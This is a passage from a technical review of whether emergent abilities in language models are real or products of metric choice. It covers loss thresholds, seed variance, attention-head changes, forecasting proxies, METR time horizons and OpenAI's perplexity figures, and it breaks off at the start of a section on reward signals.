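- **Rebuilding images.** They trained small networks to compress photographs and reconstruct them. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the share of images with an error below a fixed cut-off, performance jumped at a certain size.
- **Recognising handwritten characters.** Networks that classified single characters improved gradually. A jump appeared when a network got credit only for classifying every character in a group correctly.
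- **Recognising handwritten digits.** The same thing happened with an older type of network and groups of up to ten digits.

These experiments prove that the choice of metric alone can create a jump, but they cannot show that it caused any particular jump in a language model.

### What the argument assumes

For exact match, the false assumption that token errors are independent matters less than it seems. Training loss measures the probability of each token given that all the earlier ones are correct. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance of sampling the whole answer, whether or not errors are independent, and Hu and colleagues start from this product. The formula p^L then requires only that the probabilities be about the same for every token, although this is also false in practice. (If several answers are acceptable, or the same answer can be split into tokens in different ways,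 the true success rate will be higher.)

The formula for edit distance depends more heavily on independence because it also counts what happens after the first mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models become more likely to make errors when their earlier output contains errors. In a manual review of failures on three benchmarks for AI agents, about 20% of those on GAIA, 33% on WebShop and 48% on ALFWorld seemed to fit this pattern. These tasks have many steps, so the effect on a five-digit sum may be much smaller. But if one wrong digit makes the next more likely to be wrong, the expected number of errors will be higher than L(1 − p). The smooth edit-distance curves for GPT-3 are therefore an empirical finding about those models, which the formula alone doesn't guarantee.

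The most important assumption is that loss falls smoothly on the task itself. Scaling laws describe average loss over large amounts of text, and a particular skill could improve suddenly without changing that average much. Wei and colleagues had checked this for LaMDA on six BIG-Bench tasks. On all six, loss was already improving at sizes where the usual metrics were flat, which supports the idea that those metrics hid progress. But on the three tasks where the model had to write an answer, the loss curve also bent at the size where performance began to rise sharply. If the bend is real, the models started to improve faster at that point, and the metric only exaggerated the change.

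Wei and colleagues offered more evidence against the metric explanation. They rescored three emergent BIG-Bench tasks with metrics that give credit for partly correct text, including BLEU and ROUGE, and the jumps remained. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that these two metrics are far from linear. BLEU multiplies the shares of matching one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences, so the score is zero if any share is zero. The three-word text "hello there general" gets a BLEU score of 0 even when compared with itself, because it contains no four-word sequence. In simulations, ROUGE-L-Sum fell sharply when the error rate per token rose from 5% to 10%. A graded score can therefore produce a jump too, and whether a metric gives partial credit matters less than how it responds to small changes in p. But this criticism does not apply to BLEURT, which Wei and colleagues also used and which relies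 on a trained model to judge the text.

Schaeffer and colleagues therefore conclude only that some reported emergent abilities appear to be products of the analysis, and they say that language models may still have other emergent abilities. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, also says that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported cases.

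### When only the right answer is useful

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an ability. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* illustrates the argument for partial credit with the sum 100 + 278, where 376 seems a much better answer than −9.34. According to the same article, Wei thinks that only the right answer matters in arithmetic, and that the original reports of emergence were therefore sound.

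Both can be correct. Someone who wants to use a model for bookkeeping needs to know how often its sums are exactly right, and a model that goes from 3% to 59% has become far more useful. Finding out whether the model learned arithmetic suddenly requires a score that can also measure improvement in its wrong answers.

Gradual improvement is also not necessarily predictable. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and colleagues do not explain how to predict which metrics will show a jump, or when. Their formula gives part of the answer for sums, where each answer has a known length and p can be measured in small models. It is harder to apply to a task such as writing a program, where many answers are correct and no single p describes them.

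## Do sudden jumps survive graded metrics?

People who call an ability emergent may mean any of three things. The first is that a score jumps as models grow, as when GPT-3's accuracy on two-digit addition went from 12% to 56%. The second is that the model changes suddenly inside, for example by acquiring a method for carrying digits. The third is that nobody could have predicted the improvement from smaller models.

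Any of these three claims can be true without the others. The formula p^L gives a score that stays near zero and then rises, with no sudden change inside the model. A sudden change inside the model could also be predictable if a warning sign comes before it. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation is about the score, while much of the evidence against it concerns the other two claims.

### A threshold in training loss

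If a binary metric creates a jump, a graded one should remove it. Du, Zeng and colleagues tested this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), where they compared models by training loss instead of size. They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of the same English and Chinese text, and tested checkpoints on 12 benchmarks. They also trained 28 models of up to 6 billion parameters on at most 500 billion tokens.

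Models with the same loss got about the same results, whatever their size. On eight benchmarks, performance improved steadily from the start. On the other four, the three large models stayed at chance level until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. The 28 smaller training runs never got far above chance on these four, which were MMLU, C-Eval (a Chinese exam benchmark), and the English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

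Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two graded metrics. The probability of the correct option began to rise at the same threshold as accuracy. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved earlier, but only towards 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability. A model that always puts 100% on option A scores 1.5 if each letter is correct equally often, so a model can improve from 1.5 to 0.75 without knowing any of the answers.

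This may also explain why jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues rescored LaMDA with the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that those scores are averages over the options. If so, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than that. The smooth curves would then mostly show smaller models becoming less overconfident while still guessing. But the averaging is an inference from how low the published scores are, and this explanation would fail if Schaeffer and colleagues calculated the score differently.

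Some other smooth metrics have a similar weakness. In 2023, Xia and colleagues found that the probability models gave to the text of the correct answer rose smoothly on almost all the BIG-Bench tasks they examined. Du and colleagues reply that wrong answers also became more probable, and that the probabilities of correct and wrong answers separated only late in training. A model can become more likely to write 40,962 because it has learned that sums have numbers as answers, which makes 40,952 more likely too.

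The evidence for the threshold has gaps. Du and colleagues used graded metrics only on MMLU and C-Eval, so exact match could still explain the flat stretch on GSM8K, where each answer takes several steps. On MMLU, a model might know the answer but not how to give it as a letter. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that attributes the sudden rise on MMLU to learning this format. But the format cannot be the whole explanation, because results on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved steadily from the start. Du and colleagues think the two tests differ because MMLU's questions are harder.

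A threshold in loss is also different from a jump with model size. For a fixed amount of training text, Du and colleagues use the scaling law

L(N) = L∞ + (N₀/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size can remove, N₀ is a constant and α is positive. Loss reaches a threshold η when the model has N₀(η − L∞)^(−1/α) parameters. Below that size the model guesses, and above it performance depends on how far the loss has fallen. Suppose, for illustration, that L∞ is 1.7 and α is 1/3. Going from a loss of 2.2 to 2.1 then requires a model twice as large, and getting to 2.0 requires one nearly five times as large. Since the measured scores climbed gradually once loss passed 2.2, a graph against model size would show a flat line that bends upwards, without a vertical leap.

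There is some evidence of sharper changes with model size. Berti and colleagues describe experiments in which Gu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies into a large collection of web text. Models abruptly began to learn the biographical facts once they passed a certain size, and also once biographies passed a certain proportion of the mixture. Both transitions remained when Gu and colleagues measured loss on held-out text, a graded score.

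The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' own models, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model splits it into tokens. They could not check the threshold on other public models. Pythia is a family of open models with published checkpoints, but its largest model never scored above chance on MMLU or GSM8K, and Meta had not released LLaMA's checkpoints. Berti and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Elhady and colleagues in which two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly on downstream tasks.

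### What a digit score reveals about carrying

Berti and colleagues object to edit distance because an answer can look right without showing any skill at arithmetic. For example, a model that adds each column separately and never carries would answer 83,775 for 52,318 + 31,467. The correct answer is 83,785, so the model gets four of the five digits right and is one edit away. On the running example, 23,475 + 17,487, the same model would answer 30,852 and get only two digits right, because that sum has three carries. Its digit score therefore depends on how many carries the sums contain.

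The objection is therefore correct about what the score measures, but it does less to weaken the argument about jumps. In random four-digit additions, the units column never receives a carry, and each of the next three columns receives one about half the time. A model that never carried would get about 64% of the last four digits right. If a larger model suddenly learned to carry perfectly, the digit score would rise from 64% to 100%. Counting digits makes such a jump look smaller, but a smooth curve is still some evidence that it didn't happen. A better test would score only the digits in columns that receive a carry, where the score would rise from 0% to 100%.

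Berti and colleagues also say that the rescored GPT-3 curves are irregular for several answer lengths, and that Schaeffer and colleagues give no error bounds or statistical test for their claim that the curves match the formula. These are fair objections to calling the curves "smooth", but they don't establish a jump, since an irregular line through four models could have many causes.

Another complaint is that graphs of exact match on larger tests use a logarithmic vertical axis, which, as Berti and colleagues point out, makes the final rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look unremarkable. On such an axis, a rise from 1% to 10% takes up as much space as a rise from 10% to 100%. The axis is still sensible for showing that small models score above zero, which was the purpose of the larger tests.

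### Different outcomes from the same recipe

Most scaling graphs show one training run per model size. A number called the seed determines each run's random starting weights and the random order in which it presents the text. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) cites an experiment in which changing a single starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ could affect the trained network as much as replacing all the starting weights.

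Zhao and colleagues studied how this affects apparent jumps. They trained small models on addition, using 200 different seeds at each size, and on counting from one number to another, using 250. They trained the addition models on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The models wrote their answers backwards and received hints marking each digit's position, which makes it easier to extend the method to longer numbers.

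At many sizes the runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly failed. As models got larger, the most common result jumped from failure to success. The average accuracy and the share of runs above 20% accuracy rose much more smoothly. A simplified example shows how both can be true. Suppose that successful runs score 90% and failed runs score 0%:

| Relative model size | Share of runs that succeed | Average score | Most common score |
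|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 0% |
| 2 | 30% | 27% | 0% |
| 4 | 60% | 54% | 90% |
| 8 | 90% | 81% | 90% |

A researcher who trains one model of each size will probably see a jump from 0% to 90%, but the size at which it appears depends on chance. On the counting task, one of Zhao and colleagues' random seeds produced a sudden jump and another produced a nearly straight line, with the same data and settings.

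Almost no individual run scores the average of 54%. The average can also show trends that no successful run follows. When Zhao and colleagues made the counting models wider, the successful runs kept improving, but average accuracy fell before it rose again because fewer runs succeeded at intermediate widths.

Averages can jump too. In another experiment, models learned to turn English statements into questions. When the share of training sentences with a clause nested in the middle reached 10%, average accuracy on the hardest questions jumped from near 0% to about 80%. At that point, each run either had learned the correct grammatical rule or was still moving the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, which always gave the wrong answer on these questions.

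The two groups did not disappear under graded scoring. For addition, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with the highest loss on any one token in the correct answer. This metric changes smoothly as a model improves, but it does not give partial credit, because one badly predicted token still gives a long answer a bad score. They avoided the average loss because errors were rare and would barely have affected it.

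For MMLU, the graded metric was the ordinary loss. Researchers replaced the weights in the final attention layer and output layer of Qwen2.5 models with random ones, then continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. With 10% MMLU questions, 80 versions of the half-billion-parameter model split into a group near 0% accuracy, which had not relearned the answer format, and a group at or above the 25% expected from guessing. Their losses also formed separate groups, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the loss distribution had a single peak (p < 0.001).

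The 1.5-billion-parameter model reliably reached the guessing level on the same mixture. But Zhao and colleagues trained it for five passes through the data and the smaller model for only two, so size may not be the only reason for the difference. Relearning a format is also a smaller achievement than acquiring the knowledge that MMLU is meant to test.

These results support part of each side's case. Individual runs differed in what they had learned, and a change of metric cannot explain that difference. But the chance of success mostly changed gradually with size. The main exception was at the bottom of the range, where models with fewer than three layers never managed the longer sums and successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. This minimum was often well below the size at which a typical run succeeded.

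Nobody has trained hundreds of copies of a model as large as GPT-3, so it is unknown how many of the published jumps depended on luck. Comparing many different models is a partial substitute. According to Berti and colleagues, Sun and Wang (2025) analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition with size on any of them. But the models also differed in design and training data, and if each one jumped at a different size, the overall trend would still look gradual.

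### Sudden changes inside a model

Researchers can find out whether the model itself changes suddenly by tracking its internal calculations during training. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using Pythia's published checkpoints for five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds at each size. One task was to complete a repeated string, so that after "1 … 9 1 … 8" the model should predict 9.

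All ten models with 160 million parameters and all ten with 410 million learned this, but some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, although the timing varied widely between seeds. This may explain why the share of successful runs rises with size. If every model trains for the same number of steps, a larger one is more likely to have made the jump by the end.

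The probability of the correct token, a graded score, stayed very low and then jumped between two neighbouring checkpoints. At the same time, several attention heads, the components that control how much information each token takes from the tokens before it, also changed. Some had been spreading their attention almost evenly and now focused on the previous token or on the token to be copied.

Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns of 16 heads from the later checkpoint and imposed them on the earlier one. This recovered most of the improvement, which is good evidence that the new patterns caused the improvement. They had chosen the 16 heads that helped most individually, so the experiment does not rule out that other heads could have had the same effect.

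A leap in probability can still exaggerate how sudden the learning was. If the probability of the right token goes from 0.0001 to 0.01 and then to 0.5, the first step is larger in relative terms but barely visible on an ordinary graph. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring copying on a logarithmic scale. In Pythia models, the advantage in predicting a repeated random sequence was 0.022 at 1.07 billion training tokens and 9.7 at the next checkpoint measured. This jump does not depend on a threshold, because the score is graded, but the gap between checkpoints limits how precisely its speed can be estimated.

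Sudden changes like these may not show up in a benchmark result. Baherwani and colleagues found that the same model learned different examples of one task at different times, so an average over many examples would rise more gradually. They also trained a small model to predict 16 bits, each determined by three bits of the input. Its total loss fell in steps, and each step they examined coincided with the model learning the rule for one bit. A language model that learns thousands of skills in this way could have an almost perfectly smooth average loss.

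All of this evidence comes from simple skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters. It also concerns changes during training, whereas the original claims of emergence came from comparing finished models of different sizes. Berti and colleagues favour a stricter definition of emergence, proposed by Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, which requires a simple internal mechanism that explains the behaviour. By that standard, the shape of a curve can't settle whether an ability is emergent, and most of the 137 abilities that Wei and colleagues listed remain untested.

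### Sudden but predictable

The Pythia results show that a jump can be sudden without being unpredictable. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, when the models could barely copy, the heads that attend to the previous token had already reached about ten times their starting strength. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* reports the same order of events in seven sets of checkpoints from three model families. Measuring those heads would have given a warning that a copying score could not, but only to someone who knew which heads to measure. Researchers had learned that by studying models that could already copy.

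Du and colleagues' threshold has a similar implication. Results from models with a loss above 2.2 would not show that MMLU scores were about to improve. But models of different sizes follow the same curve, so once a small model had been trained long enough to cross the threshold, researchers could predict when a larger one should start improving.

Steep rises can also be stable enough to extrapolate. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, fitted S-shaped curves to the best results that models achieved with a given amount of training computation. Curves based on earlier models held up well for later ones on four of six benchmarks, but in mathematical reasoning later models kept exceeding them. (Forecasting methods have a section of their own.)

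Before testing a prediction, researchers have to decide when an ability appeared. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* at first used the point where a run reached half of its highest score, but an outlier late in one run made that definition useless. Wang (2026), in *Coupled Scaling*, found a more general problem when reanalyzing four training trajectories released with *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026), a study of whether models acquire skills in a common order. Wang tested whether the order in which models learn two tasks is more consistent across models when one task is a component of the other.

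The answer depended on how Wang summarised each accuracy curve. Agreement was 2.9 percentage points higher for related tasks than for unrelated ones using the area under the curve, but 6.8 points lower using the steepest single improvement. Both estimates were consistent with no difference. Four trajectories are too few to settle the question, but the reversal shows that the apparent order of emergence can depend on how a jump is defined, even when individual answers are scored the same way.

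### When only a correct answer is useful

Jason Wei argues in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that the metric argument does not convincingly refute emergence. If only a fully correct answer is useful, as in bookkeeping, a jump in exact match is a real change even when the underlying improvement is gradual.

Usefulness can change more abruptly than exact match does. Suppose a correct answer saves £1 and a wrong one costs £9 to put right. A model that is right 59% of the time loses money, and it is worth using only if it is right more than 90% of the time. In the previous section's example with five-token answers, the model must get each token right 98% of the time to reach that threshold. The sensible decision changes there from not using the model to using it, although nothing special happens inside the model.

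The threshold depends on the user as well as the model. When answers are very easy to check, as passwords are, a model that is right 3% of the time may already be useful, because it will succeed after about 33 independent attempts on average. A model with an exact-match score near zero can therefore be valuable to someone guessing passwords even if it is useless to a bookkeeper.

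## Which scores best forecast capability?

To forecast what larger models will be able to do, researchers need a score that follows a steady trend and also measures success at the task. Training loss usually follows a steady trend and accuracy measures success, but predicting accuracy from loss is hard.

### From log-likelihood to accuracy

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, looked for the point where the connection breaks. They tested five families of models, with up to 13 billion parameters, on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. Accuracy on each question comes from a chain of calculations:

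1. Take the log-likelihood of the correct option, log p, where p is its probability among everything the model could write.
2. Convert it to the probability p.
3. Renormalise, by dividing p by the total probability of all the listed options.
4. Give a score of 1 if the correct option has the highest renormalised probability, and 0 otherwise.

For example, the options might be 40,962 (correct), 40,952, 50,962 and 40,970. Here are made-up probabilities for three models of increasing size:

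| Model | p of 40,962 | p of 40,952 | p of each other option | Renormalised p of 40,962 | Brier score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 1 |
| Medium | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Large | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.23 | 1 |

The medium model has learned to add columns but often fails to carry, so it gives 40,952 a higher probability than the correct answer. The probability of the correct answer rises from each model to the next, but its renormalised probability halves before it recovers. The Brier score (summed over the options, with lower scores better) gets worse and then better, and accuracy falls from 1 to 0 and then returns to 1.

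Schaeffer and colleagues measured how common such reversals are by correlating each question's score with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a science test, about 90% of questions had a correlation above 0.75 when they used the log-likelihood. Converting it to p did not change rank correlations, because the models stay in the same order. Renormalising cut that share to about 40%. Switching to the Brier score changed little, but accuracy reduced the correlations further.

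Much of the predictability is therefore lost before answers are marked right or wrong. The renormalised probability and the Brier score are both continuous, but they depend on the probabilities of the wrong options as well as the correct one. For any given p, the probability on the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude. Accuracy also depends on how that probability is divided. If the correct option has a renormalised probability of 0.4, the model is right when the other three have 0.2 each and wrong when one of them has 0.6. The 2023 paper on emergence showed that using the Brier score can remove a jump, but a curve without jumps can still be hard to extrapolate.

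However, a score can be easy to forecast even if it doesn't correlate with computation, such as accuracy on a question that every model in a family gets right. Averages over many questions may also be more predictable than single questions, as Zhang and colleagues' curves for whole benchmarks suggest. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that shifts between wrong options don't cancel out in an average, because accuracy depends on whether any single wrong option beats the correct one. They suggest forecasting each wrong option separately, but have not shown that such forecasts work.

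### Predicting an expert's solution

Another approach is to keep the model's probabilities but measure them on text that shows how to do the task. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, gave models complete expert solutions and recorded how well they predicted each token, without having them write anything. A solution to the running example might begin "5 + 7 = 12, write 2, carry 1". A model that still gets the sum wrong might already give "carry" a high probability at that point.

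They combined ten statistics with eight ways of weighting the tokens, which gives 80 proxy metrics. Each one is a weighted average over the solution:

proxy = Σ(weight × statistic) / Σ(weight)

One statistic gives each token a 1 if the model's top choice matches the expert's token and a 0 if not. If a model predicts two common tokens correctly and misses one rare token, its average score is 2/3 when all tokens count equally, but 0.18 when each common token has a weight of 0.1 and the rare one has a weight of 0.9.

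Patel and colleagues first used the proxies to rank 18 reasoning models on six hard benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. Three strong open-weight models wrote the expert solutions, and the researchers kept the ones with wrong answers. They chose or fitted each proxy on four benchmarks and tested it on the other two, for all 15 possible pairs. These are the average rank correlations with the models' actual accuracy:

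| Predictor | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary web text | 0.36 |
| rBridge (loss on expert solutions, weighted by the expert's own probabilities) | 0.33 |
| One proxy metric | 0.54 |
| Three proxy metrics combined | 0.78 |
| All 80 combined in a linear formula | 0.81 |

The single proxy the procedure chose most often was the top-choice statistic with extra weight on rare tokens. This average of binary scores beat two continuous ones. For ranking these models, scoring many relevant steps mattered more than scoring each step on a continuous scale.

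The method still needs accuracy results from other benchmarks to choose the proxies. The correlation of 0.81 may be somewhat too high, because 60% of the models in each test were also used to select the formula, although on different benchmarks. Ranking existing models is easier than predicting how well a future one will do.

In a separate experiment that came closer to forecasting, Patel and colleagues extrapolated accuracy from early training checkpoints to later ones that had used up to 18 times as much computation. Forecasts based on their proxy had about half the error of forecasts based on loss or computation. In a third experiment, they used small models' scores on the proxies to rank 25 possible training datasets for a one-billion-parameter model. This took about 10,000 times less computation than an equally good ranking based on the small models' benchmark results.

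### Time horizons and their thresholds

The best-known trend line in AI forecasting is built from binary scores. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with 50% probability. METR (2026) uses about 230 tasks, which each model typically attempts eight times, and marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. It then fits the formula

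P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

where t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This resembles the two-parameter model from test theory, with log h as ability and log t as difficulty.

Some tasks have a continuous result, such as how much faster a program runs, so they need a pass mark to be used in the formula. If the pass mark is a 20% speed-up, a 19% speed-up counts the same as a program that crashes. Raising the mark to 40% would make success rarer and shorten every model's horizon, unless the human times also rose to match the harder goal. The growth rate would change only if the higher mark affected some models more than others. For example, if older models often just managed 20% while newer ones easily passed 40%, a higher mark would make progress look faster.

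The 50% success rate is another threshold. For a required success rate q, the formula gives a horizon of

h × ((1 − q)/q)^(1/β)

With β = 1, a model with a four-hour horizon at 50% has a one-hour horizon at 80% and a horizon of only 2.4 minutes at 99%. If β is the same for every model, changing q shortens all the horizons by the same factor and leaves the growth rate alone. But newer models might have a different β, as in this invented example:

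| Required success rate | Older model (h = 1 hour, β = 1) | Newer model (h = 4 hours, β = 2) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 hours | 8 hours | 2 times |
| 50% | 1 hour | 4 hours | 4 times |
| 80% | 15 minutes | 2 hours | 8 times |

If the two models came out a year apart, the horizon would double every twelve months at a 20% success rate, every six months at 50% and every four months at 80%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the published 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve. The 80% trend is therefore not an independent check on the 50% trend, and both depend on the curve having the right shape.

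Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questioned that shape. METR's formula assumes that each tenfold increase in human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Fithian instead estimated the shape of the relationship from the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, and found that difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Increasing a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A model that improved at a constant rate would move quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and then seem to slow down. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better under several proper scoring rules, which are methods of scoring probabilities, such as the Brier score.

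The trend has held up to other changes in method. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and for people's failed attempts. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that horizons estimated from overall success rates alone are usually within 25% of those from the full data. Neither analysis tested different pass marks. METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the trend is least certain for the strongest models.

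### Gaps that close on one metric and grow on another

The choice of metric also affects forecasts of whether cheaper models will catch up with the best ones. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares a frontier developer, whose spending on training computation grows exponentially, with a developer whose spending stays constant. Both benefit from better hardware and algorithms, so effective computation grows exponentially for both, but faster for the frontier developer.

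They call a metric "meek" if the gap between the two developers always shrinks to zero in the long run, and "mighty" if it does not. If P(C) is performance with effective computation C, a meek metric satisfies

P(b^t C₀) − P(a^t C₀) → 0 as t grows

for all growth rates b > a > 1 and any starting point C₀. They prove that every metric with an upper limit is meek, provided that more computation never lowers performance. Both developers approach the same limit, so the distance between them disappears. A percentage score is the obvious example.

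A metric with no upper limit that grows regularly enough is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C. For both developers, log C eventually grows in proportion to time, but at different rates, so the ratio between their values of log C becomes constant. Taking another logarithm turns that ratio into a constant gap in log log C.

Two metrics computed from the same answers can fall on opposite sides of this line. In the next table, the frontier model's error rate drops to a quarter of its previous value each year, while the cheaper model's error rate halves.

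| Year | Frontier accuracy | Cheaper model's accuracy | Gap in accuracy | Ratio of error rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0 points | 1 |
| 1 | 90% | 80% | 10 points | 2 |
| 2 | 97.5% | 90% | 7.5 points | 4 |
| 3 | 99.4% | 95% | 4.4 points | 8 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 97.5% | 2.3 points | 16 |

After the first year, a forecaster looking at accuracy would expect the cheaper model to catch up, while one looking at error rates would expect it to fall further behind. Engineers often count "nines of reliability", where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. On that scale, the gap grows by 0.3 nines every year.

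Fogelson and colleagues argue that nines may be the more natural scale for extrapolation. They start from the p^L rule for answers of many tokens. When errors are rare, this rule makes the error rate roughly the loss per token times the number of tokens. Because loss follows a power law, the number of nines rises linearly with the logarithm of computation. Halving the error rate takes roughly 90 times as much training computation under one widely used scaling law. The argument assumes that errors are independent, as the p^L rule does, and it ignores the part of the loss that no model can remove.

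The right metric depends on what users value. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the code every few hours and wants it to be right each time, so the benefit stops growing once the success rate reaches 100%. The other wants the agent to complete the longest tasks it can with an acceptable error rate, and task length has no upper limit. The first engineer will eventually see little difference between cheap and expensive models, but the second will keep seeing one.

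Harm can rise while the error rate falls. If a model misbehaves half as often each year but the damage per incident triples, expected harm grows by 50% a year. The theorems describe only the long run, and in the table the gap in accuracy is still larger after four years than at the start.

### Requiring repeated success

Once models score close to 100%, accuracy can show forecasters little further progress. One remedy is to give credit only when a model is right every time. Kelly and colleagues (2026) did this in *Humanity's First Exam*, a test of questions that people find easy. The top models got 96–98% on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

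The drop shows how widely a model's mistakes are spread across questions, which the single-try score does not. A model that always failed the same 3% of questions and passed the rest would score 97% even if it had to succeed five times in a row. If it instead had a 97% chance of success on every question, its score would fall from 97% on one try to 86% under the same requirement. The top models' mistakes must therefore be spread over more questions than they fail on a single try.

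Requiring a model to succeed on every try can also separate models that look nearly equal. If tries are independent and questions are equally hard, success rates of 96% and 98% on a single try become 82% and 90% for five out of five tries. The effect is the opposite for weak models, where rates of 50% and 30% become 3% and 0.2%. A forecaster using only this score would therefore see a long flat stretch followed by a steep rise as models improve, as with exact match on long answers.

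### What does faster-falling loss imply?

In November 2026, OpenAI published the log-perplexity, or average training loss per token, of its models since GPT-3.5. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes using this measure to compare developers' models and inform shared safety standards. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) notes that it measures prediction rather than success at tasks.

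OpenAI measured loss on its own code, which it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Other fits give a speedup of four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

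A drop of 0.156 in loss makes a given 100-token passage about 6 million times as likely, compared with 9 times for a drop of 0.022. But these ratios are a poor guide to whether a program works, because a model can write a correct program with different variable names or with some steps in another order. If Fogelson and colleagues' rule holds, errors on tasks fall in proportion to the part of the loss that training can remove. Reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would then cut errors by about half if the irreducible loss is 0.6, but by only about a quarter if it is 0.3.

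Techkoll reports that METR researchers found no matching speedup in the Epoch Capabilities Index or METR's own index, which both combine results from many benchmarks. The researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning. Models can use that skill on the benchmarks in both indices, but the loss does not measure it.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period must have come from later training and reasoning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. But loss does not reflect the reinforcement learning that comes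 afterwards. Techkoll reports that Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also says reinforcement learning produced large gains on the Epoch index with almost no change in loss.

In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared 19 open-weight reasoning models and estimated that the Epoch index rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same loss. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that rate did not depend on lower loss (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). A formula using both loss and release date explained 90% of the variation in the index. The sample was small and included no models from the leading closed developers, so the proportion could be quite different for OpenAI's models.

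The trend itself is also open to doubt. OpenAI's held-out dataset is small, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how its models split text into tokens. Ivanov found that loss on code and loss on web text gave similar results, which eases the concern that a dataset of code might favour recent models that have trained on more code. gw (2026) explains the acceleration differently in *gw's Shortform*, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the new rate may not last.

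OpenAI expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, according to overfeed.news. Reaching that range from 0.76 would take about five or six months at the new rate and roughly three years at the old one. Even with an accurate date, we would not know what those capabilities will be. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky says, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Du and colleagues could link a loss of 2.2 to improvement on MMLU only because some of their models had already fallen below that loss.

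## How do binary and graded rewards change the learning signal?

A reward sets the size and direction of each training update, and it determines which behaviour would earn the most if training went on indefinitely. Binary and graded rewards can differ in both respects.

### From reward to update

Reinforcement learning tries to raise the expected reward, which for a single question is

J = Σ π(y)R(y)

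where π(y) is the probability that the model writes the answer y, R(y) is the reward for that answer, and the sum covers every possible answer. The gradient of J, written ∇J, is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters raises J fastest. Since ∇π(y) = π(y)∇log π(y), the gradient is

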